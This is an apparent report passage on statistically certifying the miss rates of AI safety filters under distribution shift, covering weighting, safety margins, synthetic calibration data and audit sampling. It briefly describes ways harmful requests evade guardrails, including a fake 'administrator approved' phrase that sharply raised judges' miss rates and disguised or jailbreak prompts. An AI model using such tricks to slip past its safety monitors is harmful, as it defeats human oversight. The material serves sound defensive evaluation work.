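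Even a random sample of conversations can leave out part of the traffic. For its representative estimates in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI sampled uniformly, but only from text-only conversations with ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models. These are sensible limits for protecting privacy and keeping the test manageable, but people with something to hide may be more likely to opt out. If 30% of harmful requests came from users who had opted out, and a filter missed 15% of those requests and 5% of the others, its true miss rate would be 8%, but the estimate from a sample without those users would be 5%.

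## Can reweighting or a safety margin correct the mismatch?

A developer who can't collect better examples can give more weight to source examples that resemble deployment positives, or leave room for a mismatch by calibrating to a stricter target than the filter has to meet. Weighting requires an estimate of how much more or less common each input is in deployment than among the source examples, while a margin requires only a limit on how far the two distributions differ. The developer can't get either from the source examples alone.

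### Weighting each example by its density ratio

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended conformal prediction to new inputs that come from a different distribution than the calibration examples. Each calibration example counts in proportion to its density ratio, w(x) = q(x)/p(x). For a safety filter that receives a new input x, the rule is to use the highest threshold at which

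(weight of calibration examples below the threshold) + w(x) ≤ α × (weight of all calibration examples + w(x)).

If every weight is 1, this is the earlier condition (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. The w(x) on the left counts the new input as a miss, as the 1 added to m did. The threshold can change from one input to the next because it depends on the new input's weight.

Suppose a developer has 160 blunt requests and 40 disguised ones, but real harmful requests are half blunt and half disguised, and the lowest scores all belong to disguised requests. Each blunt example has weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each disguised one has weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With a target miss rate of 5%, the unweighted rule lets nine of the 40 disguised examples fall below the threshold, and the weighted rule lets three. With many more examples in the same proportions, the true miss rate would be 12.5% without weights and 5% with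 them.

An input with a very large density ratio w(x) gets flagged whatever its score. With 199 source examples whose weights average 1 and a 5% target, this happens once w(x) exceeds about 10.5. The source contains too few such inputs to show how the classifier scores them.

The theorem has two main requirements. The first, called overlap, is that every kind of harmful input that occurs in deployment must also be possible in the source. *KMM-CP* (2026), which chooses weights by matching calibration examples to a sample of test inputs, also relies on overlap. The second is that the ratio must be correct up to a constant factor, because multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing.

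Tibshirani and colleagues also assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. This assumption holds automatically for a safety classifier when the weights use the whole input, because the classifier gives the same input the same score in calibration and deployment. If the weights use only a summary such as the topic, the distribution of scores within each topic must also be the same in calibration and deployment.

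Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data so that some conditions became more common, then repeated the experiment on 5,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target covered 82.2% of the shifted measurements. With the exact weights, coverage was 90.8%, but it varied more between splits.

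Unequal weights add variation because they reduce the effective sample size, which is roughly (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). For the 200 blunt and disguised requests, this is 40,000/312.5, or 128. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large ratios may require a larger calibration set before its limits on risk become informative.

### Why unlabelled traffic doesn't provide the weights

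Tibshirani and colleagues note that a large unlabelled sample of new inputs can be enough to estimate the ratio. That works for wing sections because every new measurement belongs to the population of interest. In a safety filter's traffic, almost every input is harmless, but the weights have to be estimated for the few harmful ones.

If a share π of traffic is harmful, input x arrives with probability (1 − π)b(x) + πq(x), where b and q are the distributions of harmless and harmful inputs. Suppose the harmful inputs change and the new ones don't overlap with the old at all. The total variation distance between the old and new traffic is then π. If one input in 10,000 is harmful, the probability of any event changes by at most 0.0001.

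Suppose that 5% of harmless requests mention a chemical and that harmful requests switch from never mentioning one to always doing so. The share of all traffic that mentions a chemical rises by 0.01 percentage points. An operator would need about 19 million requests for this rise to reach two standard errors, even if they knew the earlier share exactly.

A change that appeared only in harmful requests would be easier to detect. If all harmful requests started using a strange cipher, a million requests would contain 100 of them, and a search for unusual text might find them. But someone would have to decode them and judge them harmful, which would make them labelled examples.

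*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) measures how large a change in traffic has to be for a monitor of classifier scores to detect it. In simulated streams, a monitor that compared the latest 100 scores with a fixed reference detected the change in at least 80% of streams only once 20% of the inputs came from the new distribution. A monitor that added up small deviations over time needed 4%, and took about 930 inputs to raise the alarm. Even 4% is 400 times the share in the example. The first monitor's false-alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a broader mix of harmless prompts that included code and creative writing.

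If an operator estimated weights from all traffic, the weights would measure how closely each source example resembles ordinary requests. A harmful prompt that reads like chemistry homework would get a large weight because many students ask about chemistry, whether or not any attacker writes that way.

### Weights that collapsed for three of four classifiers

Even with a sample of the right inputs, the density ratio is hard to estimate for text. A common method trains a second classifier to tell source inputs from deployment inputs and converts its probabilities into ratios. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) applies this method to embeddings, which represent a prompt's content as lists of numbers, because estimating the ratio from raw text would be infeasible. The embeddings still have hundreds of dimensions, and the paper notes that the estimated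 ratios can become highly unbalanced when the shift is large.

Leong found an extreme form of this problem in safety classifiers. For each of four classifiers, Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish the embeddings of 300 calibration prompts from those of a shifted set, and limited the resulting weights to between 0.1 and 10. The embeddings had 768 to 4,096 dimensions. For Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and Text-Moderation, the regression separated the two groups perfectly, so every calibration prompt received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, the correction had no effect, and no error message appeared. The effective sample size was about 300 out of 300, which would normally be reassuring.

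With so many dimensions and so few prompts, a regression can separate groups that don't really differ. Leong randomly split one set of prompts into two groups and trained the regression on their Text-Moderation embeddings. It assigned 94% of the training prompts to the right group, but did no better than chance on new ones. The same test caused no collapse with the fourth classifier, a version of the language model DeBERTa, although its embeddings have the same number of dimensions. So the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation.

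Leong tried reducing the embeddings to the 32 directions in which they vary most on two classifiers, and this restored useful weights for both. The table shows coverage, here the share of shifted prompts whose correct label was among those the method allowed. The target was 90%.

| Classifier | Coverage before reduction | Coverage with 32 dimensions | Gain | Effective sample size with 32 dimensions |
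|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.5% | 88.5% | 33 points | 19.6 of 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 69.0% | 89.5% | 20.5 points | 85 of 300 |

The remedy is sensitive to the number of dimensions. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and both classifiers' weights collapsed with 128. Llama Guard's result also rests on the equivalent of about 20 equally weighted prompts, just above the minimum of 19 for a 5% target.

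These gains don't show that weighting would correct a certified miss rate. All of Leong's calibration prompts were harmless and all of the shifted prompts were harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs. A test of the miss-rate rule would calibrate on one set of harmful prompts and deploy on another. The weights were also approximate, partly because Leong fixed the new input's weight at 1. When the calibration weights had all collapsed to 0.1, this choice alone made the method stricter, moving the cutoff from the 90.3rd to the 93rd percentile of the calibration scores. Some of the small improvements before the reduction to 32 dimensions therefore came from the fixed weight rather than from adapting to the shift.

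Leong tested the coverage gain only on the shift labelled "temporal", which consists of 292 jailbreaks from public collections and isn't ordered by date. Allowing both labels raises coverage without telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, and Leong didn't measure how often the method did this. The regression also used a target sample made up entirely of harmful prompts, which an operator with unlabelled traffic wouldn't have.

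Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, prove upper and lower limits on the true risk that depend on the error in the weights and on any shift the weights don't capture. In their experiments, failure rates stayed close to the target under shifts where unweighted methods failed. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) makes an upper limit on the ratio a system setting, so the ratio doesn't have to be estimated. A developer can do this when the shift comes from their own changes to a model, but they can't limit how attackers change.

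### Certifying each known type of attack

Weights are unnecessary if one threshold works for every mixture the filter might face. Suppose deployment positives are an unknown mixture of known attack types, where type g has share λ_g and miss rate F_g(τ). The overall miss rate is

λ₁F₁(τ) + λ₂F₂(τ) + … ,

which is a weighted average and can't exceed the highest miss rate of any type. If the filter misses at most 5% of each type, it misses at most 5% of any mixture. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use the same reasoning to motivate their work on distribution shift.

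The developer finds such a threshold by applying the calibration rule to each type separately and using the lowest result. Lowering a threshold never adds misses, so the guarantee holds for every type. The filter doesn't have to classify inputs by type.

Pooling the examples doesn't give this protection. Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the means are 3 for blunt requests, 1.5 for disguised requests and −1 for harmless inputs. If 80% of the calibration examples are blunt, a 5% target miss rate on the pooled examples gives a threshold of about 0.69. The filter then misses 1% of the blunt requests and 21% of the disguised ones. If half of real harmful requests are disguised, the overall miss rate is 11%, and it approaches 21% if attackers stop using blunt requests. Calibrating each type separately lowers the threshold to −0.145, where the filter misses 5%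 of disguised requests and almost no blunt ones, but false alarms rise from 4.6% to 19.6%.

The hardest type determines the threshold for all types, which may cause too many false alarms. If "hijacks" were listed as a type, the detector ProtectAI-v2 would have to flag more than half of all harmless documents, according to the earlier calculation from Biswas's results.

Separate calibration also requires more examples. Meeting a 5% target takes at least 19 examples of each type, or 190 for ten types. These guarantees hold only on average over calibration sets, so the filter may miss more of one type than intended, and an attacker who can test the deployed filter may discover which. To be 95% sure that all ten types meet the target, the developer can allow each type a 0.5% chance of exceeding it. This takes at least 104 examples of each type, or 1,040 in all.

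If a share u of harmful requests belongs to unlisted types, the filter may miss all of them, and the limit on the overall miss rate becomes (1 − u)α + u, where α is the target for the listed types. With u = 10% and α = 5%, the limit is 14.5%. A developer who could show that unlisted types make up at most 2% of harmful requests could still guarantee 5% overall by calibrating each listed type to 3.06%. Without such evidence, the certificate covers only harmful requests of the listed types.

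The types also have to be narrow enough to avoid pooling examples with different miss rates. A single type called "disguised requests" would be too broad, since the Gemini probe missed far more of the automated red-team prompts than of the known jailbreaks.

### What a margin costs

The developer can use the earlier limits on the error to work out how strictly to calibrate. If no harmful input is more than four times as common in deployment as in the source, the true miss rate is at most four times the certified one. For a 5% target, the developer therefore calibrates to 1.25%, which takes at least 79 examples. If instead the total variation distance is at most 0.04, the developer subtracts four percentage points from the target and calibrates to 1%, which takes at least 99 examples. If the bound on the distance is 0.05 or more, the subtraction leaves nothing to calibrate to, and the developer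 can guarantee the target only by flagging everything.

The chi-squared divergence provides a limit between these two. It measures the average size of the density ratio's departures from 1, so a few extreme ratios don't automatically ruin it. Write w for the density ratio and define

ρ = average of (w − 1)² over source examples.

Let α be the filter's miss rate on source examples at threshold τ, and let M be 1 for a missed example and 0 otherwise. The average of M over the source is α, while the average of wM is the miss rate in deployment. Because w − 1 averages to zero, subtracting α from M changes nothing, and

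F_Q(τ) − α = average of (w − 1)(M − α).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an average of products is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average of (w − 1)² is ρ and the average of (M − α)² is α(1 − α), so

F_Q(τ) ≤ α + √(ρα(1 − α)).

The right-hand side is concave in α, so the limit also holds on average over calibration sets. Cauchois and colleagues write the formula with 2ρ under the root, which fits a definition of the divergence with a factor of one half. A developer who takes a value of ρ from elsewhere has to check which definition that value is based on.

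Weighting would reduce the effective sample size to about n/(1 + ρ), so the value of ρ also determines how much information is lost. In the example with 160 blunt and 40 disguised requests, ρ is 0.5625, which gives 200/1.5625 = 128 again.

The next table compares the false-alarm rates of different margins for a 5% target. The rates are calculated assuming that scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 2 for source examples and −1 for harmless inputs.

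| Assumed limit on the mismatch | Calibrate to | Fewest examples | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 5% | 19 | 8.8% |
| Density ratio at most 2 | 2.5% | 39 | 14.9% |
| Density ratio at most 4 | 1.25% | 79 | 22.4% |
| Total variation at most 0.02 | 3% | 33 | 13.2% |
| Total variation at most 0.04 | 1% | 99 | 25.0% |
| Total variation of 0.05 or more allowed | Impossible | – | 100% |
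| Chi-squared at most 0.1 | 1.35% | 74 | 21.5% |
| Chi-squared at most 1 | 0.23% | 438 | 43.5% |

With the fewest possible examples, the threshold is the lowest calibration score, so a single odd example determines how the filter behaves. Developers would want several times that many examples.

The best way to bound the shift depends on its form. If deployment scores have mean 1.5 instead of 2, the density ratio has no upper limit and the total variation distance is 0.197, so a margin based on either one can't guarantee a 5% miss rate. The chi-squared divergence is only 0.28, and calibrating to a 0.67% miss rate is enough to guarantee 5% in deployment, but the false-alarm rate is then 30%.

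These margins are simple because of a result by Cauchois and colleagues, who considered every score distribution within a given divergence of the source. For a broad class of divergences that includes chi-squared, the worst-case threshold across these distributions is an ordinary percentile of the source scores at a stricter level. That level depends on the target and the size of the allowance, but not on the scores. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives the total variation version, in which the adjustment is plain subtraction. If the real shift is somewhat larger than the allowance, the guarantee weakens gradually.

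A developer can also combine a margin with weights. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) separates a shift in the inputs from a change in how outcomes depend on them, so that the worst-case allowance can treat the two differently. Similarly, a developer who knew the mix of languages in real harmful requests could weight the examples by language and reserve the margin for differences within each language.

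### Margins measured in score units

Some shifts lower every score a little instead of making some inputs more common. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow for both kinds of change. In their model, every score may move by up to ε, and a further share d may move anywhere. They prove that the worst case has a simple form, so the developer of a safety filter can account for it by calibrating to α − d and then lowering the threshold by ε.

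With ε = 0.5 and d = 0, this method handles the shift from mean 2 to mean 1.5 exactly. The threshold drops from 0.355 to −0.145, the true miss rate is 5%, and false alarms are 19.6% instead of the 30% that the chi-squared margin required. Raising d to 2%, which allows that share of requests to have any score, increases false alarms to about 27%. The method also allows for deployment inputs that never occur in the source, which density ratios and chi-squared can't handle. But if d reaches 5%, the target again can't be met.

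The difficulty is finding ε. Aolaritei and colleagues show that a limit on how far inputs move gives a limit on how far scores move, provided that the score changes at most in proportion to the change in the input. They tested their method on image datasets, where changes in pixels are a natural measure of distance. Text has no equally obvious measure, and adding a few words can change a classifier's score a great deal.

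Data from the source can justify a margin for sampling error, but not for a mismatch. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes a related method that adds a fixed radius to the threshold. Statistical theory can supply a radius large enough to cover the gap between a sample and the population it came from, which for a safety filter is P. The paper also derives a radius from conformal prediction, but says this radius doesn't generally guarantee that the true distribution lies within that distance of the sample.

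Xu and colleagues combine weighting with training that brings the score distributions closer together. On six datasets, their method reduced the coverage gap to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those from a worst-case method. That is a useful compromise for forecasting, but for a filter with a 5% target, a remaining gap of about three percentage points would be more than half the target.

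### An attacker who changes what the classifier sees

Ray calculates a margin for a specific threat. A guardrail calibrated on ordinary violations faces an attacker who can alter the text the judge model reads, within a fixed budget such as a maximum number of extra tokens, while the harmful action stays the same. Let η be the largest increase in the miss rate such an attacker can cause at any threshold. For a single decision, the miss rate under attack is at most α + η. If η is below α, calibrating to α − η restores the original guarantee.

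This has the same form as the total variation margin, but a developer can examine η directly by attacking the judge. Attacks can only give a lower limit on η, however, and the guarantee needs a proven upper limit. Ray added one 16-token phrase claiming that an administrator had approved the action, and at a threshold of 0.5 the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested. Taken at face value, increases this large rule out the correction for those judges at a 5% target. But the test had only 35 violations and one threshold, and Ray says that it can neither certify nor refute calibration with a margin.

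Ray's other calibration test shows that strict targets become impractical with few examples. At a 5% target, all 23 judges blocked everything because splitting the 35 violations in half left only 17 or 18 for calibration, and the rule requires 19. At a 10% target, the language model Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests. A margin would have made these thresholds even stricter.

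### Who can justify the size of the margin?

Cauchois and colleagues call the choice of divergence and its size "a longstanding problem" and suggest estimating the size from the calibration data. Their method searches for regions of the input space where the model does worst and sets a margin large enough to protect every region above a minimum size. They reason that future data could shift at least as much as the existing data already vary. They describe the approach as well motivated but heuristic.

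When applied to a safety filter, the method can find only weaknesses that show up in the source examples. If all the examples are blunt English requests written by the same model, even the worst region may look safe, and the method will produce a small margin. It could therefore produce the smallest margins for the least varied calibration sets, which need the most protection.

Earlier shifts could also guide the choice of safety margin, but their effects vary too much to settle on one number. Cauchois and colleagues cite a study that built new test sets for two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures closely. Error rates rose by 50% to 100%, which a safety margin of a factor of 2 would cover. Among the safety classifiers above, the Gemini probe's miss rate was 4.9 times as high on red-team prompts as on short attacks, and Prompt-Guard-2's was 69 times as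 high on hijacks as on jailbreaks. Covering a 69-fold increase would mean calibrating to a miss rate of about 0.07%, which takes nearly 1,400 examples.

**Sensitivity analysis** doesn't require choosing a margin in advance. Researchers use it in observational studies, where patients who received a treatment may differ in unrecorded ways from those who didn't. *Simultaneous Inference for False Discovery Proportions under Sensitivity Models for Observational Studies* (2025) describes the procedure, in which a number Γ measures the strength of hidden bias and Γ = 1 means there is none. Researchers raise Γ until their conclusion no longer holds and report that value, called Γ*. A high Γ* means only a strong hidden bias could overturn the result.

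For a miss-rate certificate, the calculation is short. Suppose a developer calibrates to 1% and could tolerate a true miss rate of 5%. The conclusion that the filter is good enough then holds if at least one of these conditions is true:

- no harmful input is more than 5 times as common in deployment as in the source;
- the total variation distance is at most 0.04;
- the chi-squared divergence is at most 0.16, which is 0.04² / (0.01 × 0.99).

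When the source is a file of real incidents, the limit on the density ratio restricts how much inputs can differ in their chance of being collected, r(x). *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) uses a similar limit, in which a hidden factor can change a person's odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ. Here, the density ratio between deployment and source is r̄/r(x), where r̄ is the average of r(x) over deployment inputs. If the most noticeable inputs are at most five times as likely to enter the file as the least noticeable, the ratio can't exceed 5. It is easier for a safety team to discuss whether a fivefold difference is plausible than to discuss a total variation distance.

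A single extreme case can make this worst-case limit useless. *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (2022) makes this objection for treatment studies and proposes limiting the average strength of hidden bias instead. The chi-squared condition likewise limits an average for a certificate, so it can allow a kind of request to be 20 times as common in deployment as in the source if it remains rare enough. For example, a kind that rises from 0.02% of the source to 0.4% of deployment contributes only about 0.07 to ρ.

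*A Pilot Design for Observational Studies* (2019) emphasizes that sensitivity analysis gives the amount of bias that would change a conclusion, not the amount actually present. A certificate with Γ* = 5 would just hold under a change like the one from short attacks to red-team prompts for the Gemini probe, if the factor of 4.9 also applied at the stricter threshold. It might well not, because the same shift can raise the miss rate by a larger factor when the target is stricter. The developer would have to measure the factor again at the threshold in use, with harmful inputs from deployment.

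## Can a small sample of real harmful inputs anchor the certificate?

A random sample of about a hundred real harmful inputs can certify a miss rate by itself, however poor the source examples are. In the simplest valid design, the developer chooses a threshold τ using only the plentiful source examples, fixes it, and then counts how many of the real inputs score below it. If the real inputs are independent draws from the harmful inputs that occur in deployment, the count follows a binomial distribution whose rate is the filter's true miss rate, F_Q(τ). The exact 95% upper limit is the highest miss rate that would produce a count this low or lower at least 5% of the time. With 2 misses in 100, the limit is 6.2%.

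Poor source examples put the threshold in the wrong place, but the developer can detect the error by counting misses on real inputs. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, where real requests have a mean score of 1.5 instead of 2, the threshold meant for a 5% miss rate misses 12.6% of them. The developer would see about 13 misses in 100 real inputs, which gives an upper limit of about 20% on the miss rate.

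The developer needs 59 real inputs with no misses to support a 5% limit on the miss rate, because a filter that misses 5% of such inputs would catch all 59 with probability 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 5%. Good filters often fail such a small test by chance, so a larger sample that allows a few misses is worth the extra work.

| Misses allowed | Real inputs needed to support 5% | Chance that a filter with a 2% miss rate passes |
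|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

The limit doesn't hold if the developer fails the test, lowers the threshold and counts again on the same inputs. The developer can instead list the candidate thresholds beforehand and divide the 5% chance of error among them. Five candidates at 1% each would need 90 inputs without a miss. An ordered search needs fewer inputs. The developer starts with the most cautious candidate, moves up one at a time, stops at the first one whose upper limit is not below the target, and keeps the last one that passed. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove that this kind of search keeps its confidence level however many candidates there are.

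If every possible threshold is a candidate, the ordered search is the same as Tong and colleagues' stricter rule applied to the real inputs. With 100 real inputs, it selects the second-lowest score as the threshold. The source examples then do not affect the certificate, but they still help to train the classifier and compare its versions without using up real inputs.

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, warn against relying on the ordinary calibration rule's guarantee when the calibration set is small, because it holds only on average across calibration sets. With 59 real inputs and a 5% target, the rule sets the threshold at the third-lowest score. The true miss rate is then above 5% for about 43% of calibration sets, and above 10% for one set in twenty.

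All of these numbers assume independent random draws. A file of reported incidents doesn't meet that assumption, and neither does a sample in which one user wrote 40 of the 100 requests.

### How synthetic and real scores can work together

A developer with 15 real harmful inputs can't certify 5% from them alone. Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, propose a method, SPI for short, that adds a large synthetic set while keeping a guarantee based on the real one. For a safety filter, it works like this:

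1. Score the m real and N synthetic harmful examples, and sort each list.
2. For each rank that a new real input could hold among the m + 1 real scores, compute a window of positions in the synthetic list. If real and synthetic scores had the same distribution, the input with that rank would fall inside its window with probability at least 1 − β, where β is a setting the developer chooses.
3. When a new input arrives, find its rank among the real scores and look up the window. If its score is inside the window, map it to a neighbouring synthetic score. If not, map it to the nearer end of the window.
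4. Flag the input if the mapped score reaches the threshold that the ordinary rule would set on the synthetic examples.

The windows limit how far the synthetic set can move the result. Bashari and colleagues prove that the procedure amounts to using the synthetic threshold if it lies between two of the real scores, and otherwise using whichever of those two scores is nearer.

They give two bounds. One says that the miss rate is within β plus a shift term of the target, where the shift term measures the total variation between the ranked real and synthetic scores. The experiments used β = 0.4, so this bound alone would allow a miss rate of 45% at a 5% target, though the paper explains that such an error would require an unlikely extreme case. The other bound is more useful here. It depends only on m, N, β and the target, and it holds for any synthetic data, even data that the developer selected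 or adjusted after looking at the real scores. With 15 real examples, 1,000 synthetic ones and β = 0.4, it gives these limits:

| Target miss rate | Lowest possible average miss rate | Highest possible average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 6.25% |
| 5% | 0% | 6.25% |
| 10% | 6.25% | 18.75% |

At a 5% target, these settings give a range from the bottom of the scale to the lowest real score. SPI therefore uses either the synthetic threshold or the lowest real score, whichever is lower. The usual rank argument gives the limit of 1/16, or 6.25%.

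The basic version covers all labels together. A miss-rate certificate needs the label-conditional version, which runs the procedure separately within each class. For a safety filter, only the harmful class matters.

### What happened when the synthetic images were poor

Bashari and colleagues tested the label-conditional version on 30 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each class they used 15 real images and 1,000 images generated with Stable Diffusion from the prompt "A photo of a [class name]". They repeated the experiment 100 times. A miss here means the method left the correct label out of its set of plausible labels.

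| Class | Synthetic images only, 5% target | SPI, 5% target | Real images only, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiral | 99.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Siberian husky | 43.3% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Rock beauty | 31.5% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Lighter | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.8% |

Calibrating on synthetic images alone exceeded the 5% target in 22 of the 30 classes. The worst class was "admiral", which is a butterfly in ImageNet, but the generator probably drew naval officers. A language model could fail in the same way by generating examples that don't fit the intended category of harm.

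SPI kept the miss rate close to 6% even for these classes, but the last column shows that the protection came from the real images. With 15 real images and a 10% target, the ordinary rule uses the most extreme real score, which is also the limit that SPI falls back on. The two methods had the same miss rates for the three classes with poor synthetic images. SPI's sets were slightly larger, averaging 4.2 labels for the husky compared with 4.0, which would mean more false alarms in a filter.

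Good synthetic images helped. For "lighter", SPI had a lower miss rate than calibrating on the real images alone. Its miss rate also varied much less from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points instead of 6, which matters to a developer who calibrates only once.

At a 10% target, poor synthetic data did more damage. SPI missed 19.6% of the huskies, close to its ceiling of 18.75% and about three times the miss rate with the real images alone. The sets were smaller, at 2.4 labels instead of 4.0, but that would not justify the extra misses in a safety filter.

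*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor method that calculates three thresholds: one from the real data at the target α, one from the real data at a looser level α + ε, and one from the real and synthetic data together at α. The method uses the combined threshold if it lies between the two real-data thresholds, and otherwise uses whichever of those two is nearer. With 99 real harmful inputs, a 5% target and ε = 2%, the threshold always lies between the fifth and seventh lowest real scores, so the average miss rate can't exceed 7%. The paper calls ε an "admission cost" and proves that synthetic data can't help without some relaxation of the target.

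A developer who can't accept a miss rate above 5% would have to set α + ε to 5%, and the 99 real inputs already certify that rate without any synthetic data. So synthetic examples don't lower the rate that a given real sample can certify. They help by making the threshold steadier, but only if they resemble the real inputs.

For a new kind of harm, a developer may have no real examples at all. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) suggests measuring the gap between real and synthetic data on past tasks. Suppose a developer has measured how far the synthetic miss rate fell short of the real one for ten earlier kinds of harm. If the new kind is exchangeable with those ten, the probability that its gap exceeds the largest of theirs is at most 1/11, or about 9%. Exchangeability is a strong assumption here, because new kinds of harm often attract attention for being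 unlike the old ones.

### Synthetic labels on real inputs

A language model can also label real inputs instead of writing new ones. This removes any doubt about whether the inputs resemble deployment and leaves only the model's labelling mistakes as the remaining errors, which experts can measure on a subsample.

Prediction-powered inference uses this idea. Suppose the developer wants to know what share of messages are both harmful and missed by the filter. A model judges N messages, experts judge n others from the same population, and the model also judges the experts' n messages. The estimate is

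(average of the model's verdicts on the N messages) + (average of expert verdict minus model verdict on the n messages).

The second term corrects the model's bias, so the estimate is right on average even if the model's labels are inaccurate. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano add an upper confidence limit to this estimate to build a threshold rule.

For example, suppose the model marks 2% of 100,000 messages as missed violations. Experts check 1,000 other messages, of which the model marked 20. They find that it marked seven wrongly and overlooked two, so the correct count is 15. The corrected estimate is 2% − 0.5% = 1.5%, with a standard error of about 0.30 percentage points, compared with 0.38 points from the experts' labels alone. Adding the model's verdicts therefore improves precision about as much as 600 extra expert labels would, which is a useful but moderate gain.

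The method doesn't directly certify a miss rate because, as Bashari and colleagues point out, a guarantee within one class would require knowing which unlabelled inputs belong to it. The developer can instead estimate the share of all messages that are harmful and missed, and divide it by the share that are harmful. This fails when misses are rare, because 1,000 randomly chosen messages will usually contain none, so the experts can't check how well the model recognizes them.

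Chen and Li (2026), in *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction*, use synthetic labels earlier, to learn a threshold that varies with the input. They correct the labels' bias as above, then calibrate on a separate set of trusted labels. They prove that the overall guarantee holds however the threshold was learned, as long as nobody used the trusted set before calibration. The choose-then-test design relies on the same principle. Across eight regression datasets, the synthetic labels made coverage more even between easy and hard inputs, which an overall miss rate doesn't measure.

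### Auditing messages that the filter passed

The methods so far assume that someone has found the real harmful inputs, including those the filter missed. If one message in 10,000 is harmful and the filter misses a tenth of those, a random audit of 10,000 unflagged messages finds about 0.1 misses on average. An audit that finds none is compatible with misses making up as much as 0.03% of unflagged traffic. The filter catches harmful messages amounting to 0.009% of all traffic in this example, so its miss rate could be as high as about 77%.

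Sampling more heavily just below the threshold finds misses much faster. The estimate stays unbiased if the developer weights each miss by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose a filter catches 900 harmful messages in a month and passes 10 million messages, 100 of which are harmful. The developer can afford 30,000 labels and divides them by score:

| Unflagged messages, by score | Messages | Misses among them | Labels | Misses found on average | Weight of each |
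|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 1% | 100,000 | 80 | 20,000 | 16 | 5 |
| Next 9% | 900,000 | 15 | 5,000 | 0.08 | 180 |
| Lowest 90% | 9,000,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.003 | 1,800 |

This audit finds about 16 misses, compared with 0.3 for a uniform sample of the same size. These weights are more reliable than estimated density ratios because the developer sets the sampling probabilities and so knows them exactly. The weighted misses and the harmful messages that the filter caught can together serve as a calibration set drawn from real traffic.

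The lowest band is still a problem. Most audits find no misses there and estimate about 80 misses instead of 100. Skipping the band would save 5,000 labels, but the audit could then never detect a disguise that gives harmful messages scores close to zero. Even with those labels, finding no misses in the band is compatible with up to 5,400 misses there, six times the number of harmful messages the filter caught. Reducing that limit to 50 would take about 540,000 labels. Oversampling near the threshold is therefore an efficient way to find and study misses, but setting an upper limit on the miss rate still requires many labels in the lowest band.

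A second classifier could help by sorting the low-scoring messages again. If it's unrelated to the filter, it may give high scores to some of the disguised requests that the filter scored near zero.

### How platforms audit what they didn't remove

Social media companies have published audits of this kind. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has run daily for over a year. It samples from everything that users viewed that day. An item with C views and a risk score s gets the sampling weight

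C × (s + ε),

where the small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. A language model labels the sample, and the estimate divides each item's contribution by its selection probability. Compared with sampling by views alone, using the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy.

Dobi and colleagues also simulated sampling that depends more strongly on the risk score. Using the score itself narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring it narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but reduced the effective sample size to 8% of the nominal one. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because the few violations with low scores then carried very large weights. When the researchers made the score much less accurate, the estimate stayed unbiased,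 but its interval widened by 63%. A poor score therefore reduces precision but leaves the estimate valid, whereas a poor synthetic calibration set can make it invalid.

Pinterest's audit measures prevalence, the share of views that went to violating content. It reflects what the safeguards missed, but calculating a miss rate also requires the number of violations they stopped. Prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, further evidence that reports are a poor guide to what a filter misses.

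Meta's *Prevalence* describes similar sampling for Facebook and Instagram, with more samples taken where violations are more likely. For very rare violations, Meta often finds too few examples to make an estimate, so it publishes only an upper limit. The audit excludes private conversations. Conversations with an AI model resemble private messages more than public posts, so a provider would need stronger privacy protections than these audits have.

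### Label errors among rare positives

Pinterest's system labels over a million items a day, so half a million labels is no longer unrealistic. But a language model's false positives can easily outnumber the real misses. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content violates a policy and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless content, about half of its positives are false. In the example with 10 million unflagged messages, of which 100 are real misses, the same labeller would wrongly mark about 10,000.

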